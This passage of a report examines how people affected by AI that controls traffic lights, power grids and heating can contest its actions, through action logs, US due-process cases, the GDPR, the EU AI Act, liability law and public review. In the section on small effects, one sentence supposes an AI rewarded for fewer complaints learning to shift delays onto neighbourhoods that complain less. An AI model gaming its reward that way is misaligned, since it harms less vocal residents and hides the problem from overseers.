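| Permission | Who let the AI change green times, and within what limits |
| Action | The change from 30 to 20 seconds of green, and when it took effect |
| Trace | The detector counts and the version of the software |
| Checkpoint | Whether anyone could have stopped the plan before it reached the street |
| Validation | What checked the plan, and whether it used the same faulty data |
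| Recovery | When the old plan could come back, and who could restore it |
| Contestation | Where to complain, who decides and what remedy is possible |

Each action would have an identifier that a person could cite without seeing the whole technical log. The operator would state who reviews complaints, how long it keeps the evidence and what remedies it can offer. People who never used the system could also complain, which is essential on a road, where the driver is not the AI's customer. Once a dispute begins, the operator would keep the relevant records past their normal deletion date.

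Shi and DiFranzo warn against solving the problem by recording everything. A log of every number plate's movements through the city would make the courier's case easy to prove, but it would invade everyone else's privacy. They propose different views of the same record instead. An engineer might see the full trace, while an affected person would see only the action that involved them, the reason given and who is responsible.

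Physical systems need one change to this scheme. An agent that cancels a booking can send the passenger a reference number, but the operator of a traffic light doesn't know who is waiting at it. The place and time could serve as the identifier instead. If every signal cabinet displayed its number and a web address, the courier could enter that number and 8:05 on Tuesday, see which signal plan was in force and which system chose it, and fill in a form to request a review. The courier would supply the van's location record, so the city would not have to track anybody.

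## Legal routes to appeal and remedy

A complaint form on a traffic signal cabinet helps only if the city chooses to provide it and answers the complaints. When an operator refuses to review an action, the affected person must rely on the law. A household facing disconnection over an unpaid bill can often demand a hearing before losing service, but a driver who waits an extra ten seconds at a red light usually has no legal claim.

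### A hearing before the power goes off

In October 1972, Willie and Mary Craft moved into a former duplex in Memphis, Tennessee, that still had two sets of gas and electricity meters. The next year, the city's utility, which used an ordinary computer for billing rather than AI, began sending them two bills a month. They hired a contractor to combine the meters, but the contractor did the job badly and the double bills continued. The utility cut off their service five times. Mary Craft missed work to visit its offices, where no employee gave her a satisfactory explanation or told her who could correct the account.

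The dispute led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978). The justices ruled six to three that before cutting off a customer who disputed a bill, the utility had to explain how to object, including where, when and to whom, and offer a meeting with an employee who had the power to correct mistakes. The utility's final notice had only warned customers to pay or lose service. The version of its leaflet sent to about 40 percent of customers offered help with payment but didn't mention disputes.

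The utility argued that customers could already ask a court to block a disconnection, or sue later for damages or a refund. The majority replied that lawsuits are slow and that most billing disputes involve too little money to justify hiring a lawyer. Many customers also can't afford to pay a wrong bill while they wait for a refund. The utility can restore the supply, but the justices called the time without it "a uniquely final deprivation". The three dissenters thought a homeowner hardly needed to be told how to complain about a bill.

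The ruling gives customers limited protection. The meeting can be informal, and the utility can still disconnect the customer afterwards if it concludes that the bill is right. The Crafts' protection also depended on Tennessee law, which gave customers a property interest in their supply by barring utilities from disconnecting them without good cause. The constitutional duty applies to public bodies. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the Supreme Court had decided that a private electricity company did not owe its customers the same hearing. Most Americans buy their electricity from private companies, so they depend on the rules of state regulators instead.

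People other than the account holder may also have rights. According to MTAS's *Notice to tenants required before city water shut-off* (1994), a federal appeals court ruled that a city should have warned tenants before shutting off their water, because without notice they could not sue the landlord in time to prevent the shut-off.

Automation can remove a check that the justices took for granted. In Memphis, a meter reader came to the house to disconnect the electricity, and left it on if the customer showed a receipt, promised that payment was in the mail or explained that illness had caused the delay. A smart meter with a remote switch makes the visit unnecessary. A utility that automates disconnections could replace this check by blocking remote shutoffs while a dispute is open and requiring a person to contact the household first.

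Some legal limits apply without an appeal. In the 1980s, for example, Maryland barred energy companies from disconnecting homes on days when the temperature fell below 32 °F (0 °C). A program can check a rule like this before every command, much as a controller enforces a maximum setpoint.

### The balancing test

In the Crafts' case, the justices applied a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 decision about disability benefits. George Eldridge had received benefits since 1968. In 1972, a state agency told him in a letter that he no longer seemed to be disabled, gave its reasons and invited him to send more evidence. He replied in writing, but the agency ended the benefits. Eldridge argued that he should have had a hearing first.

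The decision, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), asks courts to weigh three factors:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra or different safeguard would help;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Eldridge lost, partly because disability benefits did not depend on financial need. Wrongly stopping them would probably do less damage than wrongly stopping welfare, where recipients were entitled to a hearing before payments ended. The agency also relied mostly on routine medical reports, which a hearing would seldom improve. Eldridge could read his file and answer it in writing, and hearings on demand would have been expensive.

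The test can be written as a rough inequality. An extra safeguard is worth having if

(p₀ − p₁) · L > C,

where p₀ is the chance of a mistake without the safeguard, p₁ the chance with it, L the loss from a mistake and C the average cost per case. Courts don't calculate this, and L includes things without a price, such as a sick person's fear of losing heat. But the inequality shows why the same test can require a hearing for one physical action and not for another.

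Suppose 3 percent of a utility's automated disconnection orders are wrong, dispute meetings would reduce that to 1 percent, and a wrongful disconnection costs a household $400. The meetings would save households an average of 0.02 × $400 = $8 per order. If one customer in ten asks for a meeting and each meeting costs $30, the meetings cost $3 per order. The utility in Memphis also left at least 30 days between billing a customer and disconnecting them, so it had time to hold a meeting without delaying the disconnection.

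The justices had little evidence about actual error rates. They cited New York, where regulators' investigations of complaints led to an adjustment in the customer's favour 16 percent of the time. At that rate, the 33,000 complaints about high bills that the Memphis utility handled in 1973 would have led to about 5,300 corrections. The error rate for all bills was certainly much lower, because people complain mostly when they suspect a mistake.

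#### A signal change that lasts seconds

If an AI adds ten seconds to a red light and a driver's time is worth $20 an hour, the driver loses about six cents. A hearing would be worth at most that much, even if it were certain to find a mistake, and it would finish long after the light had changed. The city also can't notify drivers in advance because it doesn't know who they will be. A court probably wouldn't reach the stage of weighing costs, since a driver has no obvious property right to a green light.

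The average loss can still be large if a few vehicles lose a great deal. If one vehicle in 100,000 is an ambulance whose delay causes $50,000 of harm, ambulances add 50 cents to the average loss per vehicle, far more than the six cents of wasted time. Hearings would not help the patient, but the test also covers other safeguards. A fixed limit on how long any red light can last and a device that gives ambulances a green light would both prevent harm at little cost per driver.

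The same reasoning applies when relays disconnect a district to save a failing grid. When this happened in Britain in August 2019, stopping to consult each customer could have blacked out far more people. Any hearing has to take place afterwards and deal with the plan used to set the relays.

### When a controller acts on everyone at once

Two Denver tax cases show when American law gives people an individual hearing. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged individual landowners for paving a street, and the Supreme Court held that they were entitled to argue against their own bills. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent, and the Court held that the owners had no such right. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a rule affects more than a few people, it is impractical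 to give everyone a direct voice, and that they are protected instead by their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule.

A disconnection for arrears clearly resembles the paving bill, and a new timing plan for a junction resembles the general valuation. AI creates cases between these two. Suppose a utility has to cut demand by 2 MW on a hot evening, and a program picks the 1,000 homes whose smart-meter data suggest that the occupants will tolerate the heat best. The cut looks like a general measure because all the homes lose their air conditioning at once, but it also looks like a set of individual decisions, because the program chose each home separately and could be right about some and dangerously wrong about others.

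A practical test for telling these cases apart is whether different data about one person would have changed what happened to that person alone.

| Action | Would different data about one person have changed that person's outcome? | Most useful form of objection |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a flat for arrears | Yes | A hearing beforehand |
| Picking 1,000 homes by their predicted tolerance of heat | Yes | A quick individual exemption, and a review of the ranking |
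| Disconnecting a district to save the grid | No | A review of the emergency plan |
| Lengthening a red light | No, unless the signal identifies vehicles | A review of the timing policy |

By this test, the thermostat lock in Colorado was a general measure, but some customers still needed a way out of it. So a general measure may need individual exceptions even when nobody has decided anything about any individual.

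### Article 22 of the GDPR

European data-protection law makes a similar distinction. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. To use this right against a physical action, a person has to meet four conditions.

The system must first be processing personal data. Readings from one household's smart meter are personal data, and so are number plates read by a camera. Data from a wire loop in the road that only counts cars generally is not.

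There also has to be a decision. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *SCHUFA* that a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, an AI's list of homes to disconnect could count as a decision even if another company sends the switching commands.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI's recommendation. Article 22 applies only if the employee merely rubber-stamps the recommendation. A utility could therefore avoid Article 22 by having staff genuinely review each disconnection, though a clerk's two-second check should not count as genuine review. Genuine review would give customers much of the protection they would otherwise have to ask for.

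Finally, the decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Losing electricity in winter very likely meets this condition, but a ten-second delay at a traffic light does not.

Even then, the company may automate the decision if the person has consented, if a contract with the person makes it necessary, or if a law authorises it, as *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) explains. An energy supplier would probably rely on its contract. The customer could then give their side, contest the decision and demand that a person step in. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) lists these three rights and adds that a recital, an explanatory passage in the law's introduction, also mentions a right to an explanation.

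Lawyers argued for years about whether that passage created a real right. The Court of Justice largely settled this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, one of the rulings discussed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people have a right to an explanation they can understand of which of their data an automated system used and how, and that giving them a formula isn't enough. It suggested explaining how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

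Article 22 has a serious weakness for physical actions because it doesn't require the power to stay on while a customer contests a disconnection. A customer in Memphis could use the meeting to prevent the disconnection, but a European who relies on Article 22 alone may be without power during the human review. National rules on disconnection often protect people better.

### Articles 14 and 86 of the AI Act

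Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses the operator's side by requiring companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

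These requirements are sensible, but they don't give the courier or the tenant a right to demand an override. "Reverse" also refers to the AI's output, so an operator who can cancel a command within a second may comply with this part of Article 14 even if the room then takes 14 hours to cool.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's approach to oversight poorly suits agents built to work largely without people. The Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that each company in the supply chain has a clear role. This criticism applies better to an agent with a general login to a building's controls than to a narrow program that adjusts chilled water.

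Fewer infrastructure systems may qualify as high-risk than the Act's list suggests. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a safety component qualifies only if the government has designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity". The same traffic AI could therefore be high-risk in a city whose operator is designated but not in the next town, even though drivers face the same danger in both.

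#### The missing right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, but it excludes critical infrastructure. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, applies the right to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III "with the exception of systems listed under point 2". Point 2 covers critical infrastructure, including road traffic and energy supply. The plain-language summary on the same page omits this exception, so someone who reads only the summary could easily assume that the right covers a traffic AI.

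Neither the article nor the recital about it gives a reason. Lawmakers may have seen infrastructure AI as a matter of physical safety, since most of it acts on equipment and not on named people. The Act also exempts this category from its assessment of effects on fundamental rights, which fits that explanation. Lawmakers may also have worried that explaining how a grid's protection works could help an attacker. Both reasons are plausible for a program that detects overloaded lines but weak for one that selects individual homes to disconnect, and lawmakers could have kept the right for that kind of system.

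A household may still have a right to an explanation under the GDPR. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where the GDPR doesn't already provide this right. The people left with neither right are mostly those affected by infrastructure AI that doesn't process their personal data, such as the courier at the junction.

The European Union's 2026 amendments postponed Article 14 and the logging duties to 2 December 2027 for this category. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms that they did not postpone Article 86, which belongs to a different chapter and has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until later, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right under Article 86 before December 2027.

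### Complaint schemes and fixed payments

For an ordinary power cut, the simplest remedy is a payment that doesn't depend on fault. Under British regulations from 2015, a household that lost electricity for more than 12 hours in normal weather could claim £75 from the network company, plus £35 for each further 12 hours. The regulator has since raised the amounts.

Fixed payments avoid most problems of proof. The customer only has to show that the power was off, and the network company usually knows that already. Nobody needs to find out whether an AI, a relay or a falling branch caused the cut, or what would have happened otherwise.

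The disadvantage is that the payment doesn't reflect what people lost. A household on holiday gets the same £75 as one that had to throw away a month's insulin. Power cuts shorter than 12 hours also don't qualify, however much harm they do. The British power cut of August 2019, for example, was far too short.

A threshold also affects the operator's behaviour. Suppose a fault has cut off 10,000 homes for 11 hours. Restoring power within the next hour saves the company £750,000 in payments, but after the 12-hour mark, finishing at hour 13 instead of hour 23 saves it nothing. A payment that grew by the minute would avoid this, but it would produce many tiny claims unless the company paid them automatically.

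A British customer who can't resolve a complaint with an energy company can take it to the Energy Ombudsman for free. If the customer accepts the ombudsman's decision, the company has to comply. American customers can usually complain to a state utility commission. Drivers have no comparable scheme for complaints about traffic lights, partly because they have no account with the city that could be credited.

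### Negligence and public authorities

Someone with a larger loss may sue for negligence. The claimant generally has to prove that the operator owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of damage the law compensates. The last requirement rules out claims for many effects of infrastructure failures.

In *Spartan Steel v. Martin*, an English case decided in 1972, contractors carelessly cut a power cable while digging up a road, leaving a steel factory without electricity for 14 and a half hours. The court awarded the factory £368 for metal damaged in the furnace and £400 for the profit lost on that metal. It refused another £1,767 for four more batches that the factory could have melted if the power had stayed on, because English negligence law usually doesn't compensate purely financial losses. Under this rule, a shop might recover the value of thawed stock,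 but the courier could not recover payment for a missed delivery.

Courts may also decline to recognize a duty of care because too many people could sue. During New York's blackout of 1977, Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, fell on his building's dark stairs. In 1985, the state's highest court ruled that he could not sue the electricity company, Consolidated Edison. He bought electricity from the company for his own apartment, but the landlord held the contract for the stairs. The court wanted to keep the company's liability within manageable limits, even though a jury in another case had found the company grossly negligent. An AI failure that blacked out a city could leave people in the same position.

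Public authorities often have further protection. Many US states shield officials' policy choices from lawsuits, and those choices can include where to put traffic signals and how to time them. Texas also protects a city when a signal malfunctions, unless the city fails to correct the problem within a reasonable time after receiving notice.

This distinction is hard to apply to a learned controller. The council's decisions to favour buses over cars and to buy the AI look like policy choices. If the AI mistakes parked bicycles for a queue, that looks like a malfunction. But when it lengthens one red light to serve a busier road, no official has made that choice and nothing has broken. Courts will have to decide whether the council's protection covers such cases. In places with a notice rule like Texas's, a driver who finds a faulty signal should report it in writing, because the date of the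 report may decide a later victim's claim.

### The new EU Product Liability Directive

Injured people in the EU will have a stronger claim against the companies that make AI controllers under a new Product Liability Directive. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. Claimants don't have to prove that the developer was careless, but they still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage.

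The directive makes that proof easier. Suppose a tenant's heating controller overheats a bedroom and spoils some medicine, and the tenant has readings from a cheap thermometer. If this evidence makes the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. It must then presume that the controller was defective if any of the following is true:

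- the developer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the controller broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

If the defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. In technically complex cases, claimants may still find it excessively difficult to prove their case, even after seeing the evidence. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that each one presumed is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

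One of the directive's recitals extends the second presumption to products that lack legally required logging. Once the AI Act's logging duties begin, a developer that skimped on logging could find it harder to defend itself in court. This gives developers a stronger reason to keep useful logs than the threat of inspection alone.

The directive also covers AI that keeps learning. Judges must consider the effect of learning when they decide how safe a product should be, and a developer remains responsible for defects that arise from software under its control. If learning substantially changes a product, the law may treat the changed version as newly placed on the market. A controller sold in November 2026 could then come under the new rules, but otherwise the old ones apply.

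Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or the loss of private data. It does not cover property used only for work.

| Loss | Fixed payment for a long power cut | Negligence | New Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's spoiled medicine | Only if a long power cut caused it | Possible | Yes, if a defect caused it |
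| Injury in a fall on dark stairs | Only for the power cut itself | Possible, but the company may owe no duty | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Shop's thawed stock | Only for the power cut itself | Possible | No |
| Courier's missed delivery | No | Rarely | No |

The directive is also aimed at manufacturers, not at the city or building owner that used the product. If an engineer set dangerous limits on a controller that had no defect, the injured person would normally have to rely on negligence law.

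### Proposals in the United States

Americans injured by AI rely mainly on state law, though several proposals in Congress would add federal rules. The proposal most relevant to AI that controls physical systems is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, reported that the draft had one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

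The draft covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It could apply to an agent that runs on such a model and opens the wrong breaker, but probably not to a narrow program trained to time traffic lights. The word "unintended" also needs a careful definition. If a traffic AI delays a side street to speed up a main road, as its owner intended, the new liability would not help people on the side street.

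Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced another bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product-liability claims under federal law, which is closer to the European approach. Neither proposal is law, and both will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Effects too small to appeal

Most of these routes depend on one person having lost enough to make a claim worthwhile, but losses from infrastructure are often spread too thinly for that. If a new AI traffic plan wrongly delays 20,000 drivers by ten seconds each on 250 days a year, together they lose about 13,900 hours, worth roughly $278,000 at $20 an hour. Each driver loses about 42 minutes a year, worth $14, and few people would file a claim for that amount.

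Appeals are also a biased way to find mistakes. People with time, confidence and good English are more likely to complain, so a city that adjusts its traffic signals in response to complaints may shift delays to neighbourhoods that complain less. An AI rewarded for reducing complaints could learn to do this by itself.

A lawsuit about a brief action may also end before the court rules on that action. By the time the Crafts reached the Supreme Court, the cause of their double bills was clear and they faced no new disconnection. The Court could still decide their case because they were also claiming damages. If a driver sued only to change a signal plan, the AI might replace the plan before the court ruled.

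#### Collective actions

Combining small claims makes them worth a lawyer's time, but courts don't always allow it. In Memphis, the trial judge refused to let the Crafts' lawsuit proceed as a class action on behalf of other customers.

In the EU, approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many people under the Representative Actions Directive. They have been able to enforce the AI Act this way since 27 July 2026. For now, this is of little use against infrastructure AI, because the Act's main duties don't start until December 2027. These actions are also meant for disputes between consumers and businesses, so they suit tenants with a faulty heating service better than drivers with a complaint against the city.

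#### Regulators

A regulator can investigate before anyone has proved a loss. After the British power cut of 2019, Ofgem could demand records from several companies and compare them, which no single customer could have done.

Under the AI Act, anyone who suspects a violation can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply with the rules. According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, the authority must take complaints into account. The Act does not entitle the person who complained to a decision or compensation.

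The authorities may not be ready either. Member states were supposed to designate them by August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported after the 2026 amendments that only a few had notified the Commission of their contact points. The amendments also gave the EU's AI Office new powers, including the power to make companies retain documents. But they excluded AI in critical infrastructure from the systems that the office alone supervises, so national authorities keep much of that work. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments have the expertise and money to supervise AI agents. A new authority with a small technical staff would find a city's traffic AI a hard first case.

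#### Public review of control policies

Holmes answered that people affected by a general rule could influence whoever made it. With a learned controller, they can do this only if somebody writes the rule down. People at a public hearing can't examine signal plans that change every few minutes, but they can examine the controller's goal, limits and results. A city could publish the weight the AI gives to a minute of a bus passenger's time compared with a driver's, the longest red light it may impose, and the change in waiting times on each street. The city could review these again whenever it retrains the AI or changes the AI's goal.

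Reporting by street is important because average speeds can rise by 12 percent across a district while one street gets much worse, and that street's residents are easy to outvote. Averages can also hide harm to individual electricity customers. State commissions in the US routinely review power companies' terms, so a commission could have asked Xcel in advance what would happen to a sick customer if the company locked the thermostats in a heatwave.

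Public reviews are slow, and companies with lawyers and engineers can dominate them. They also work badly for someone with an unusual problem, such as a tenant on a home ventilator, whose risk barely changes the average. That person still needs an individual right to object, preferably one that takes effect before the power goes off.

Individual complaints can also help reviewers decide where to look. Mats Järlström's dispute over a single traffic ticket helped bring about new national guidance on yellow lights. A city might examine a junction after ten complaints in a month. It should also examine some junctions at random, because the people waiting there may not know that an AI controls the lights or where to complain.
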